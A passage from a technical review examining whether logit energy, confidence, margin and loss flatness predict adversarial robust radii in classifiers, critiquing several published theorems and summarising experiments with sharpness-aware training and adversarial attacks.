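3. The slope is the same for every input, and the first-order estimate orders the radii correctly. Since all rivals are then equally far behind, the slope that matters is the steepest among the predicted class's leads over them.

Under the first two conditions the largest logit is $(K-1)m/K$ and every other logit is $-m/K$, so

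$$E = \frac{m}{K} - \log\big(e^m + K - 1\big), \qquad \frac{dE}{dm} = \frac1K - p,$$

where $p$ is the softmax confidence. The predicted class always has a probability above $1/K$ when the margin is positive, so the derivative is negative and energy falls as the margin widens. The third condition makes the radius grow with the margin, and together they give the theorem. For $K = 2$, the derivative is the one that Qiu and colleagues found.

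But the repaired theorem gives no reason to prefer energy to the margin. Under these conditions, energy, confidence and margin all rank inputs in the same order, and ranking them by radius with the margin requires only the third condition.

With three or more classes, the second condition, that all the logits except the largest are equal, also fails for the most fragile inputs, which lie near a decision boundary. On an ordinary boundary, two classes tie for the largest logit and the rest have lower logits. If the condition held there, all $K$ classes would tie. The condition may still be nearly true for inputs deep inside a class.

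### How nearly trained networks meet the conditions

Whether the logits are centred depends partly on how the network was trained. The mean logit is the dot product of the features and the average of the last layer's weight vectors, plus the average bias. Adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change the loss, so the gradients for the different classes always sum to zero. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that training without weight decay therefore does not change the sum of the weight vectors, in the idealised limit of very small steps. If the random initial weights did not sum to zero, the trained network's mean logit can vary between inputs.

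Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, reduces this sum. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) derives that the sum shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the weight decay but not on the data. Measurements in the paper on a VGG-16 convolutional network trained on Tiny ImageNet matched the formula almost perfectly. How well centred the logits end up therefore depends on the training settings. By the formula, training for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 256 images and no momentum leaves about 68% of the initial sum if the weight decay is 0.0001, and almost none of it if the weight decay is 0.005.

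Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient separately, can introduce a shift that was absent at the start. In the simplified form that Marcotte and colleagues analyse, it moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of the gradient. For example, the gradients for one feature's weights in three classes might be −0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. These sum to zero, but one weight rises and the other two each fall by the same amount, so the sum of the weights falls.

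*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) reports that the mean logit drifted far from zero at high learning rates in language models with 16 to 221 million parameters, whose "classes" are the possible next tokens. Weight decay only slightly reduced the drift. The paper's remedy is to subtract the average output vector after every training step, which centres the logits without changing the probabilities or the loss. A centred and an uncentred model can therefore make identical predictions but have very different energies.

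Another common remedy, z-loss, penalises $\log^2 \sum_j e^{f_j}$, which is the square of the energy. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) shows that this penalty, unlike cross-entropy, changes when the same constant is added to every logit. It pushes the energy of every input towards zero, but shifting the logits can achieve this without enlarging any radius. Stollenwerk and colleagues found that z-loss leaves the mean logit negative, so it does not centre the logits.

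Centring must subtract a different number for each input. *TriScore* (2026), a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, subtracts from each class's logit that class's average on familiar data. This corrects for classes whose logits are always high, but it subtracts the same numbers from every input, so a shift that varies between inputs remains.

The second condition, equal logits for all the losing classes, holds automatically when there are only two classes. Nine of the 13 splits on which Qiu and colleagues tested E2A have two classes, but Motif-size, where they reported their largest gain and plotted the growing radii, has three.

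With more classes, the best case for the condition is neural collapse, which networks approach after very long training. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that the class averages and the weight vectors approach equal lengths and equal angles. If the features are measured from their overall average and the biases are equal, then in the limit the logits are centred and all losing classes have equal logits. But every input in a class would then have the same energy and the same margin.

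*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the collapse occurs reliably on the training set but not on the test set. Theorem 3.8 is meant for test graphs that differ from the training data, where there is least reason to expect the collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) also lists equal class sizes among the requirements for collapse.

Evidence on the third condition, equal slopes, is mostly indirect. Ngnawé and colleagues found strong agreement between margin and radius in most robustly trained image classifiers, which suggests that slopes in those classifiers vary too little, or too regularly, to disrupt the ranking. That finding is not evidence about graph networks with ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues needed the slope of each graph to draw their radius curves, but they don't report how much the slopes differed. A histogram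 of those slopes would show how far they are from equal.

### Which changes each score survives

A score that ranks inputs by radius should keep the same ranking when the logits change without changing any radius. The table compares the scores under logit changes that never affect a prediction. "Kept" means the order of the inputs stays the same, and "can change" means some pairs may swap.

| Change to the logits | Energy | Centred energy | Softmax confidence | Logit margin |
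|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one constant for all inputs | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Add a different number for each input | Can change | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Multiply by one positive constant for all inputs | Can change | Can change with three or more classes | Can change with three or more classes | Kept |
| Multiply by a different positive number for each input | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

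Temperature scaling can change which of two inputs looks more fragile by confidence, but not by margin, the gap between the two largest logits. For example, the logits (0, −1, −10) give a confidence of 0.73, and (0, −1.5, −1.5) give 0.69. Tripling all the logits raises the confidences to 0.95 and 0.98, so the second input now has the higher confidence. The second input has the wider margin both before and after, because tripling the logits triples both margins.

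The last row applies to every score. Multiplying all the logits of an input by a positive number doesn't change which is largest, but using a different multiplier for each input can put the margins in any order. So no theorem can show that the margin ranks radii in all classifiers, either. The true radius depends only on where predictions change, and logits can rise steeply or slowly between those points.

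*The Z-loss* (2016) notes that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, whereas rescaling the logits changes it. Cross-entropy therefore penalises a badly chosen scale on training inputs, but not an arbitrary shift. As a result, ordinary training constrains the margin and the confidence to some extent, but not the part of the energy that a common shift changes. It doesn't fix the scale on new inputs or make the slopes equal.

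## Whether a sharp minimum implies a small radius or low confidence

A sharp minimum does not imply a small radius, although Qiu and colleagues attribute small radii, low confidence and high energy to sharp minima. The implication fails because multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant can make a minimum far sharper or flatter without moving any decision boundary. Sharpness is more closely linked to low confidence, since one common measure of sharpness contains confidence as a factor, but this link also has exceptions.

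### Changing the weights and changing the input

Sharpness concerns changes to the weights, while the robust radius concerns changes to the input. In a two-class linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$, changing the weights by $\varepsilon$ moves the score by up to $\varepsilon\|x\|$, while changing the input by $\varepsilon$ moves it by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|$. If the input has length 10 and the weight vector has length 1, the score is ten times as sensitive to the weights as to the input.

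The sharpness of a minimum is also a single number for a whole network, because it concerns the average loss over the training data. It therefore can't explain why one input has a smaller radius than another. Explaining that requires the sharpness of the loss on each example, which the formulas of Qiu and colleagues refer to.

The word "flat" adds to the confusion because it can describe how little the loss changes around an input or around the weights. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) uses it in the first sense, which is much closer to robustness. Qiu and colleagues plot the radius shrinking during training and interpret this as a sign that the minimum is getting sharper. They don't measure how the loss responds to changes in the weights, so the plot isn't evidence that sharpness made the radius shrink.

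### Proposition 3.4

Qiu and colleagues connect the two kinds of sensitivity in Proposition 3.4. Let $L_w$ and $L_x$ be bounds on how fast the logits change with the weights and with the input, and let $L_\ell$ be a bound on how fast the loss changes with the logits. A weight change of size $\rho$ then raises the loss by at most $L_\ell L_w \rho$, and an input change of size $r$ raises it by at most $L_\ell L_x r$. Setting the two bounds equal gives

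$$r \approx \frac{L_w}{L_x}\,\rho.$$

They conclude that the robust radius is the input-space counterpart of $\rho$. But the equation only gives the input change whose bound on the loss matches the bound for a weight change of size $\rho$, and it includes no condition on whether the prediction changes.

In sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), $\rho$ is a setting the experimenter chooses before training. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, for example, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 on small photographs. For a trained network with $L_w = 10$ and $L_x = 5$, the formula gives 0.2 when $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.8 when $\rho = 0.4$, but the network's true radius at a given input is the same in both cases.

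If $\rho$ stays fixed, the formula wrongly gives a flatter minimum a smaller radius, because a flatter minimum has a smaller $L_w$. For example, lowering $L_w$ from 10 to 5 halves the supposed radius.

A more charitable reading takes $\rho$ to be the largest weight change that keeps the rise in loss below some tolerance $\tau$. This would make $\rho$ a property of the network, and it would be larger at flatter minima. According to the bounds, it equals $\tau/(L_\ell L_w)$. Substituting this into the formula gives

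$$r \approx \frac{L_w}{L_x} \cdot \frac{\tau}{L_\ell L_w} = \frac{\tau}{L_\ell L_x}.$$

The sensitivity to the weights cancels out, leaving only the sensitivity to the input, $L_x$. A flatter minimum would therefore come with a larger radius only if training had also lowered $L_x$.

The formula is exact for a two-class linear classifier if $\rho$ is the smallest weight change that flips the prediction. That change has size $|w \cdot x|/\|x\|$ and the radius is $|w \cdot x|/\|w\|$, so the radius divided by the weight change is $\|x\|/\|w\|$, as in the proposition. But doubling $w$ doubles the weight change needed and leaves the radius unchanged, so even in this case a classifier that tolerates larger weight changes does not necessarily tolerate larger input changes.

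The proof sketch ends with the claim that the prediction can't change while $L_x r$ is below half the logit margin. This is correct, and is a slightly looser version of the Lipschitz certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The radius it guarantees depends only on the margin and $L_x$, so Qiu and colleagues' inference that increasing $\rho$ enlarges this radius would require evidence that SAM widens margins or reduces $L_x$.

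Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, translate between weight changes and input changes more carefully. They work out how large a set of weight changes must be to reproduce every effect of an input change of a given size. The answer depends on the outputs' smallest sensitivity to the weights and largest sensitivity to the input, because sensitivity varies with the direction of the change. Suppose the outputs move by between 1 and 10 units per unit of weight change, depending on direction, and by at most 20 units per unit of input change. If the loss stays low for all weight changes up to $\rho$, their theorem implies that it also stays low for input changes up to $\rho/20$. Proposition 3.4 would give $\rho/2$, which is ten times larger.

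This result also relies on a linear approximation. Yoo and Yoon mainly use the translation in the other direction, to argue that training on slightly altered copies of each image, which keeps the loss low around the inputs, leads to flatter minima.

### Relative sharpness contains confidence

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) try to derive a robustness guarantee from flatness in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (ICLR 2026). Their measure, relative sharpness, multiplies the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, $W$, by the squared size of $W$. The multiplication is meant to offset rescaling between layers, which can change the raw curvature without changing the network's outputs.

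For cross-entropy loss on one example, with feature vector $\phi(x)$ and class probabilities $p_k$, the measure has a simple formula:

$$\kappa = \|W\|^2 \,\|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_k p_k(1 - p_k).$$

The sum is large when the network's confidence is low and close to zero when its confidence is high. With two classes, it is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.18 at 0.9 and about 0.02 at 0.99. If two inputs to the same network have feature vectors of equal length, the one with the sharper loss usually has the lower confidence, and with two classes it always does.

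This is the best support for the claim that sharpness goes with low confidence, but the other factors can reverse this relationship. An input with a confidence of 0.99 has a higher $\kappa$ than one with a confidence of 0.9 if its squared feature length is ten times as large. The sum also doesn't depend on which class is correct, so an input misclassified with high confidence counts as flat.

One layer is enough for Walter and colleagues' purposes because ReLUs and linear layers add no curvature. In such a network, the curvature in the earlier layers all comes from the output, so it vanishes in every layer if it vanishes at the output. They note that this doesn't hold for transformers, whose attention layers can add curvature.

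Their guarantee rests on treating an input change as a weight change. If the feature layers have a Lipschitz constant $L$, an input change of size $\delta$ moves the features by at most $L\delta$. The last layer multiplies features by weights, so a change in the features has the same effect on the logits as a suitable change in $W$. A Taylor expansion of the loss in $W$ then has a gradient term, a curvature term containing $\kappa$, and a remainder. Walter and colleagues drop the gradient term on the ground that the network is at a minimum. With $K$ classes, $d$ features and feature vectors of length at least $a$, they obtain

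$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; \frac{\delta^2 L^2}{2a^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3 K d L^6}{24a^3}.$$

Solving this for $\delta$ gives a distance within which the loss should rise by no more than a chosen tolerance. The distance grows as $\kappa$ falls, but it levels off at a value proportional to $1/L^2$, so even a perfectly flat loss would guarantee only a small distance if the features changed quickly with the input. Walter and colleagues use the bound to argue that flatness gives local robustness around the inputs where one measures it. They don't present the bound as a practical certificate.

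### The missing gradient term

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that the guarantee is false because of the dropped gradient. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples sum to zero, but each gradient need not be zero. With cross-entropy and finite weights, an example's gradient is zero only if its features are all zero, because raising the correct class's logit always lowers the loss.

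The counterexample has two classes and one feature, which is the input itself. The training data are three copies of the input $x = 1$, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The average loss is lowest when the model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. At that point, the weight's gradient from the two examples with label 1 cancels its gradient from the third.

Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the bound allows. For a loss tolerance of 0.0001, the published formula certifies a distance of 0.0299, but the rise in loss exceeds that tolerance after this move of 0.01.

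The prediction doesn't change in this example. Label 1 still has a probability of about 0.665 at an input of 0.99, and it stays ahead until the input reaches 0, so the robust radius is 1. But the bound on the loss fails, and changing its constants can't fix it, because the rise in loss is proportional to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and the bound's $\delta^2$ and $\delta^3$ terms shrink faster than $\delta$.

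Opazo also tested whether omitting the gradient term matters in trained networks, using five CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 test images (10,240 network-image pairs). For each pair, Opazo moved the feature vector in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the move was 0.1% of the vector's length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every pair, and the gradient term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. At a loss tolerance of 0.10, the distance computed from curvature alone was too long for 24.43% of the pairs. These tests changed the features directly, so they don't measure how far the images would have to move.

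A separate flaw is that adding the same vector to every class's weights can make relative sharpness arbitrarily large without changing any prediction, because it shifts all the logits equally. In the ResNets as trained, this effect was small, about 10 to 12% before weight decay reduced it. Walter and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to either criticism.

### A corrected bound

Opazo repairs the guarantee by keeping the gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and let $D$ be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For every change $v$ in the features,

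$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; \|g\|\,\|v\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\|v\|^2.$$

The second term comes from a bound on the curvature of the loss. Along any direction, the curvature equals the variance of the class weights' components in that direction, computed under the class probabilities. These components span a range of at most $D$, so their variance is at most $D^2/4$. The bound therefore holds for changes of any size, whether or not the network is at a minimum.

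For a loss tolerance $\epsilon$, the guaranteed distance in feature space is

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + D^2\epsilon/2}}.$$

Confidence affects the gradient, whose norm is at most $(1-p)D$ when the correct class has probability $p$. The gradient term shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class, so confidence is still partly linked to local stability after the correction.

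Setting the tolerance to $\log(2p)$ guarantees that the prediction stays the same, because it keeps the probability of the correct class at or above one half. With two classes, the exact distance to the boundary in feature space is the logit margin divided by $D$, so we can calculate how much the bound underestimates it. The distances in the table are in units of $1/D$.

| Confidence in the correct class | Guaranteed distance | True distance |
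|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 2.35 | 6.91 |

The guarantee is nearly exact for inputs close to the boundary. Farther away, it levels off at about 2.35 while the true distance keeps growing. It assumes the greatest possible curvature everywhere, although the loss is almost flat where the network is confident.

The distance depends on $D$ as well as on confidence. For the input with a confidence of 0.9 and $D = 1$, doubling all the weights raises the confidence to 0.988 and $D$ to 2. The guaranteed distance falls from 1.81 to 1.14, while the true distance stays at 2.20.

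The corrected bound is unnecessary for predictions, because the formula for linear classifiers already gives the exact distance to the boundary in feature space. The bound is useful mainly for limiting the loss itself. Guaranteeing a distance between images still requires dividing the feature-space distance by a Lipschitz constant for the feature layers.

### Flattening a network without changing its radii

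Walter and colleagues varied sharpness by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor $s$ between 0.25 and 50. Ignoring biases, this multiplies every logit by $s$ without changing any prediction, so every robust radius stays the same even though the sharpness changes. For an input with two classes and a margin of 4, setting $s = 5$ makes $\kappa$ more than 300,000 times smaller, because $p(1-p)$ falls exponentially while $\|W\|^2$ grows only as $s^2$.

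Curvature in the steepest direction has the same problem. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) rescaled an adversarially trained network. Depending on the scaling, the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives fell from 1,990 to 505 or rose to 7,936, but the network's robustness did not change.

In the experiments of Walter and colleagues, flatter networks had smaller rises in loss under a weak attack, with a Euclidean size of up to 0.025, for four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With $s = 50$, the loss stayed almost constant along the attack's path and then shot up. Such a jump would be expected at the decision boundary, since a network with very large logits has almost no loss while the correct class has the highest logit and a huge loss as soon as another class overtakes it. Flattening the network kept the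 loss low for longer but didn't move the boundary.

Comparing images within the same network gives more support for sharpness as a proxy. Images with a lower $\kappa$ before any rescaling could move further along the attack's path before the loss rose sharply, though the relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100. Since $\|W\|$ is the same for all images in a network, the differences in $\kappa$ come from confidence and feature length. This suggests that confidence carries some information about distance to the boundary even in standard models. However, the evidence is scatter plots without a rank correlation. The attack was also weak, lowering accuracy only from about 93% to 90.33%, and covered only a small neighbourhood of each image.

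Flattening can also make the attacks that researchers use to estimate radii fail, so that the estimates are too large. Walter and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-18 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, using projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves an image in the direction that raises the loss. Accuracy under attack was 0% at $s = 1$ and 93% at $s = 100$, the same as on clean images. But the rescaled networks also misclassified every adversarial image found at $s = 1$. At $s = 100$, a margin of 10 becomes 1,000, and a computer using standard precision rounds $e^{-1000}$ to zero, so the attack failed because it had no gradient to follow.

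Anyone who plotted sharpness against measured robustness in these networks would see a strong correlation, although the robust radii were identical throughout.

### Confident mistakes in flat regions

Walter and colleagues attacked an unscaled network and found that flat regions can be unsafe. They tracked relative sharpness over ten steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255. Sharpness rose at first, peaked near the decision boundary, where the network is least certain, and then dropped almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The attack had moved the images across the boundary into flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. The researchers call such a region the Uncanny Valley.

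These adversarial images have small robust radii, at most 8/255, because each lies within that distance of an original image that the classifier labels differently. Yet their sharpness is close to zero and their confidence is close to one, so low sharpness and high confidence don't imply a large radius.

Walter and colleagues also found the pattern in four earlier layers of a wide ResNet, where they estimated sharpness on 500 images. In individual runs of adversarial prompt attacks on three language models, the prompts moved into sharper regions and then into flatter ones.

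An adversarially trained ResNet-18 is a counterexample to the idea that sharp minima mean small radii. Its loss stayed low over distances about 20 times as large as in the standard network, but its minimum was also sharper. Walter and colleagues report a curvature of 1.0 for this network and 0.6 for the standard one, and they attribute the difference mainly to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

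Ranking models by sharpness or average confidence would thus have put these two in the wrong order. The same quantities may still help to rank clean images within one model.

### Whether sharpness-aware training improves robustness

Although the theory doesn't settle whether searching for flat minima enlarges the radius, in practice it seems to do so only slightly. Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with SAM and tested them with AutoAttack at a Euclidean distance of 32/255 (about 0.125), a quarter of the usual test distance. The table shows accuracy in percent.

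| Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (stochastic gradient descent) | 94.5 | 31.7 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 95.4 | 43.6 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.2$ | 95.5 | 48.1 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.3$ | 95.4 | 47.8 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ limit of 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 |

SAM made the networks more robust to small perturbations without reducing clean accuracy, but adversarial training improved robustness far more. The effect of $\rho$ is hard to determine precisely, because another table in the same paper lists 57.8% instead of 47.8% for $\rho = 0.3$. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The paper's opening example is a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, but the 3.4% comes from a network trained with the Adam optimiser, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent reached 11.4%.

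Zhang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple two-class model that has one reliable feature and many weak features, of average strength $\eta$, that an attacker can easily reverse. Adversarial training with perturbations of size $\epsilon$ multiplies the classifier's relative reliance on the reliable feature by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$, while SAM with weight changes of the same size multiplies it by only about $1 + \tfrac23\epsilon^2$. With $\eta = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factors are 2 and about 1.007. SAM improves robustness in this model, but it needs much larger perturbations than adversarial training to have the same effect.

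More recent evidence suggests that SAM removes only some weaknesses. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that exploit real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which do not. It also finds that networks trained with SAM are somewhat robust to small attacks. To test the first kind of perturbation separately, it takes attack directions from an ensemble of networks and measures how far an image must move in those directions to fool the network being tested. SAM left this distance largely unchanged and mainly reduced the bugs, which tend to lie in sharper regions.

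Robustness to random damage, such as noise or blur, reveals little about the robust radius, which depends on the worst direction and not on typical ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SAM networks were slightly worse than ordinary ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (32.6% against 34.9%), although two variants of SAM were slightly better. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, improved accuracy on corrupted images by adapting $\rho$ to networks with 80 to 90% of their weights removed.

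Flatness tracks adversarial robustness more closely when one measures it on attacked images. Stutz and colleagues perturbed the weights of many adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and recorded how much the loss on adversarial examples rose. The flatter networks, whose loss rose less, were generally more robust to attacks on new images. They warn against expecting the same of flatness measured on clean images. Their measure requires a new attack for each change of weights, so it takes far more computation than attacking the network once.

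Some researchers still assume that flat minima resist adversarial perturbations. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025), for example, uses this assumption to motivate a measure of how difficult each training image is.

Qiu and colleagues do not directly test whether flatter minima enlarge the radii of graph networks. The variant they label SAM perturbs the representations instead of the weights, and its reported scores are among those that look like copying errors. A direct test would be to train the same graph network with ordinary SAM at several values of $\rho$ and then attack the trained models.

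## What attacks do to energy and confidence

Whether attacked inputs have unusual logits is a separate question from whether an ordinary input's logits predict its robust radius, but people often treat evidence about attacked inputs as if it answered both.

If an attack changes an image's prediction by moving it at most 8/255, both the original and the attacked image have a radius of at most 8/255. A detector that measured the radius exactly and flagged every value up to 8/255 would therefore catch both. In a standard model, it would also flag nearly every clean image, because attacks of that size nearly always succeed. But logits only approximate the radius, and an attack can move an image to a point where the approximation is poor.

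Some evidence supports energy as a proxy for robustness on clean inputs. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) examines an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier correctly labelled all of the 6,500 training images with the lowest energy, and 82% of its mistakes were among the 9,224 with the highest energy. Midway through adversarial training, only high-energy images still produced strong adversarial examples. These results are consistent with high-energy inputs being more fragile, but they come from training images, and the paper gives no rank correlation between energy and radius.

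### The loss as a difference of two energies

Most attacks search for a perturbation that raises the cross-entropy loss for the correct class $y$. Writing out the softmax function splits this loss into two parts:

$$-\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = -f_y(x) + \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)} = E(x, y) - E(x).$$

Here $E(x)$ is the energy defined at the start, and $E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$ is the joint energy, which is minus the logit of the correct class. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used this identity to study adversarial training.

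An attack can therefore raise the loss by raising the joint energy, lowering the energy, or doing both. The table shows three ways to make the classifier predict B when the logits start at 4, 2 and 1 and A is the correct class.

| Logits of A, B and C | Joint energy | Energy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1), the original | −4 | −4.17 | 0.17 |
| (4, 9, 1) | −4 | −9.01 | 5.01 |
| (−3, 2, 1) | 3 | −2.32 | 5.32 |
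| (1, 9, 1) | −1 | −9.00 | 8.00 |

Adding the same number to every logit changes both energies equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so the identity alone doesn't determine whether the energy will rise or fall.

The cross-entropy loss changes at a rate of $-(1-p_y)$ with the correct class's logit and $p_k$ with the logit of a rival class $k$, where $p$ denotes the softmax probabilities. Once the classifier is confident in a wrong class, the loss rises by about one unit for each unit that the correct logit falls or the wrong logit rises. Raising the wrong logit also lowers the energy, because that logit is now the largest. The loss has no upper limit, so an attack can keep raising the wrong logit for as long as the perturbation limit allows.

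An attack like this is untargeted, because it succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class $t$, for example by minimising $E(x,t) - E(x)$. That loss can't go below zero, and it is already close to zero when the classifier is confident in $t$. Moving the logits from (10, 0, 0) to (1, 6, 0) gives B a confidence of 0.99, so an attack targeting B can reduce its loss only slightly further. The largest logit drops from 10 to 6, and the energy rises from −10.00 to −6.01.

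### The energy of attacked images

Experiments on standard models mostly agree with this reasoning. In *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, Beadini and Masi (2023) found that untargeted PGD gave images much lower energy than the originals, and that the energy fell further with more attack steps. Mirza and colleagues extended the comparison to more attacks on a WideResNet-28-10, a wide convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 images. As the number of PGD steps grew, accuracy fell from 94.78% to 8.58%, then to 0.18% and then to zero, and the average energy fell too.

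A follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025), repeats the analysis on standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and adds more attacks. The table combines findings from both papers.

| Attack | How it works | Energy compared with the originals |
|---|---|---|
| PGD and APGD | Raise the cross-entropy loss over many steps | Lower |
| TRADES attack | Moves the class probabilities away from their original values | Lower |
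| FGSM | Raises the cross-entropy loss in a single step | Higher |
| APGD-T | Aims for a particular wrong class | Higher |
| FAB | Looks for the closest boundary point | Higher |
| Carlini–Wagner and APGD-DLR | Reverse the gap between the top logits | Nearly the same |
| Square | Searches at random, without gradients | Nearly the same |

Whether an attack raises or lowers energy depends on its loss and on how far it optimises that loss, so the common summary that untargeted attacks lower energy and targeted ones raise it is too simple. FGSM is untargeted and uses the same loss as PGD, but it raises energy. Mirza and colleagues suggest that its single step may be too coarse an approximation to maximising the loss. Attacks on the logit gap are also often untargeted, and they barely change energy.

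An attack can lower the energy without causing a wrong prediction. The TRADES attack lowered the energy about as much as PGD did, but the classifier still labelled roughly a third of the images correctly. For some of these images, the attack had raised the correct class's logit.

The 2025 paper describes the fall in energy as a sign of decreased overall confidence, but this doesn't follow from the definition of energy. Confidence may rise or fall when energy falls. With ten classes, a change in confidence can account for at most 2.3 of the fall, so if energy falls by 10, the largest logit must have risen by at least 7.7.

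These results count against treating low energy as a sign of safety, since the attacked images had very low energy but radii of at most 8/255. But they don't directly refute the claim that energy falls as the radius grows, because the original images also had radii of at most 8/255, and PGD may have moved some of them farther from the boundary.

A single energy threshold is hard to use because both high and low energy can indicate a problem. Liu and colleagues flag high-energy inputs as unfamiliar, and Qiu and colleagues associate high energy with fragile predictions, but Beadini and Masi flag low-energy inputs as attacked. A system that flagged only high-energy inputs would let most PGD images through.

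### Why joint energy rises at the same time

Zhu and colleagues measured joint energy, which is why their finding that adversarial examples have high energy seems to be the opposite result. During 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, attacks consistently raised the joint energy of the training images.

Both findings can hold for the same image because joint energy depends only on the correct class's logit, while energy depends mostly on the largest logit. These are the same logit until an attack succeeds and a wrong class's logit becomes the largest. In the last row of the first table, the correct logit has fallen from 4 to 1 and a wrong logit has risen to 9, so the joint energy is higher and the energy is lower. Mirza and colleagues saw both changes under PGD.

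Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack that only raises the joint energy, on a standard WideResNet-28-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. It reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.39% to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for the normal attack. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 0.10% and 0.08%. An attack can therefore succeed without a term that lowers the energy.

$E(x)$ and $E(x,y)$ are easy to confuse. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial images as lying in regions of high energy and low density. Low density corresponds to high $E(x)$, but the paper plots distributions of $E(x,y)$.

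They also report the average energy difference between clean images and their attacked versions, but don't specify which energy they used. It was 10.18 in a standard model, 1.46 after adversarial training with PGD and 1.01 after TRADES. Across six models, a smaller difference always went with higher accuracy under attack. Mirza and colleagues found a similar trend for both energies among eight robust models. The difference is useful for understanding adversarial training, but it can't replace an attack because computing it requires attacking every image. The average also compares whole models rather than inputs to one model.

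### Stopping at the boundary or continuing past it

An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, such as FAB, ends almost exactly on the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero and the confidence can't be much above one half.

An attack with a fixed perturbation limit can continue past the decision boundary. If the margin changes at a constant slope $s$, an image with radius $r$ starts with a margin of $sr$. Moving it a distance $\varepsilon$ across the boundary gives the wrong class a margin of $s(\varepsilon - r)$, which exceeds the original margin when $\varepsilon$ is more than twice $r$. With a radius of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, the new margin is three times the original. In a two-class model, a margin of 2 would become 6, and the confidence would rise from 0.88 to 0.998.

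In this simple case the margin still predicts the radius perfectly, since the attacked image is three times as far from the boundary as the original. But the wider margin doesn't show that the prediction is correct. In real networks the slope can also change along the way, as in the flat regions where Walter and colleagues found confidently misclassified images.

High confidence can make an attack easier to detect from the network's internal activations. *SafetyNet* (2017) combines a classifier with a detector that looks for unusual patterns in these activations. Adversarial examples with high confidence in the wrong class tended to have more abnormal activations. Those with low confidence were harder for the detector to spot, but a rule that rejects uncertain predictions could catch many of them. Attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector produced examples with low confidence,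 so each check could catch some examples that the other missed.

### Confidence after adversarial training

Adversarial training may make confidence more informative at attacked points. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, give a short argument. Let $\rho$ be the average over all inputs of the worst loss within the allowed perturbation. If some perturbation gives a wrong class a confidence of at least $p$, the correct class has at most $1-p$ there, so the loss is at least $-\log(1-p)$. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average,

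$$\text{share of inputs with such a perturbation} \le \frac{\rho}{-\log(1-p)}.$$

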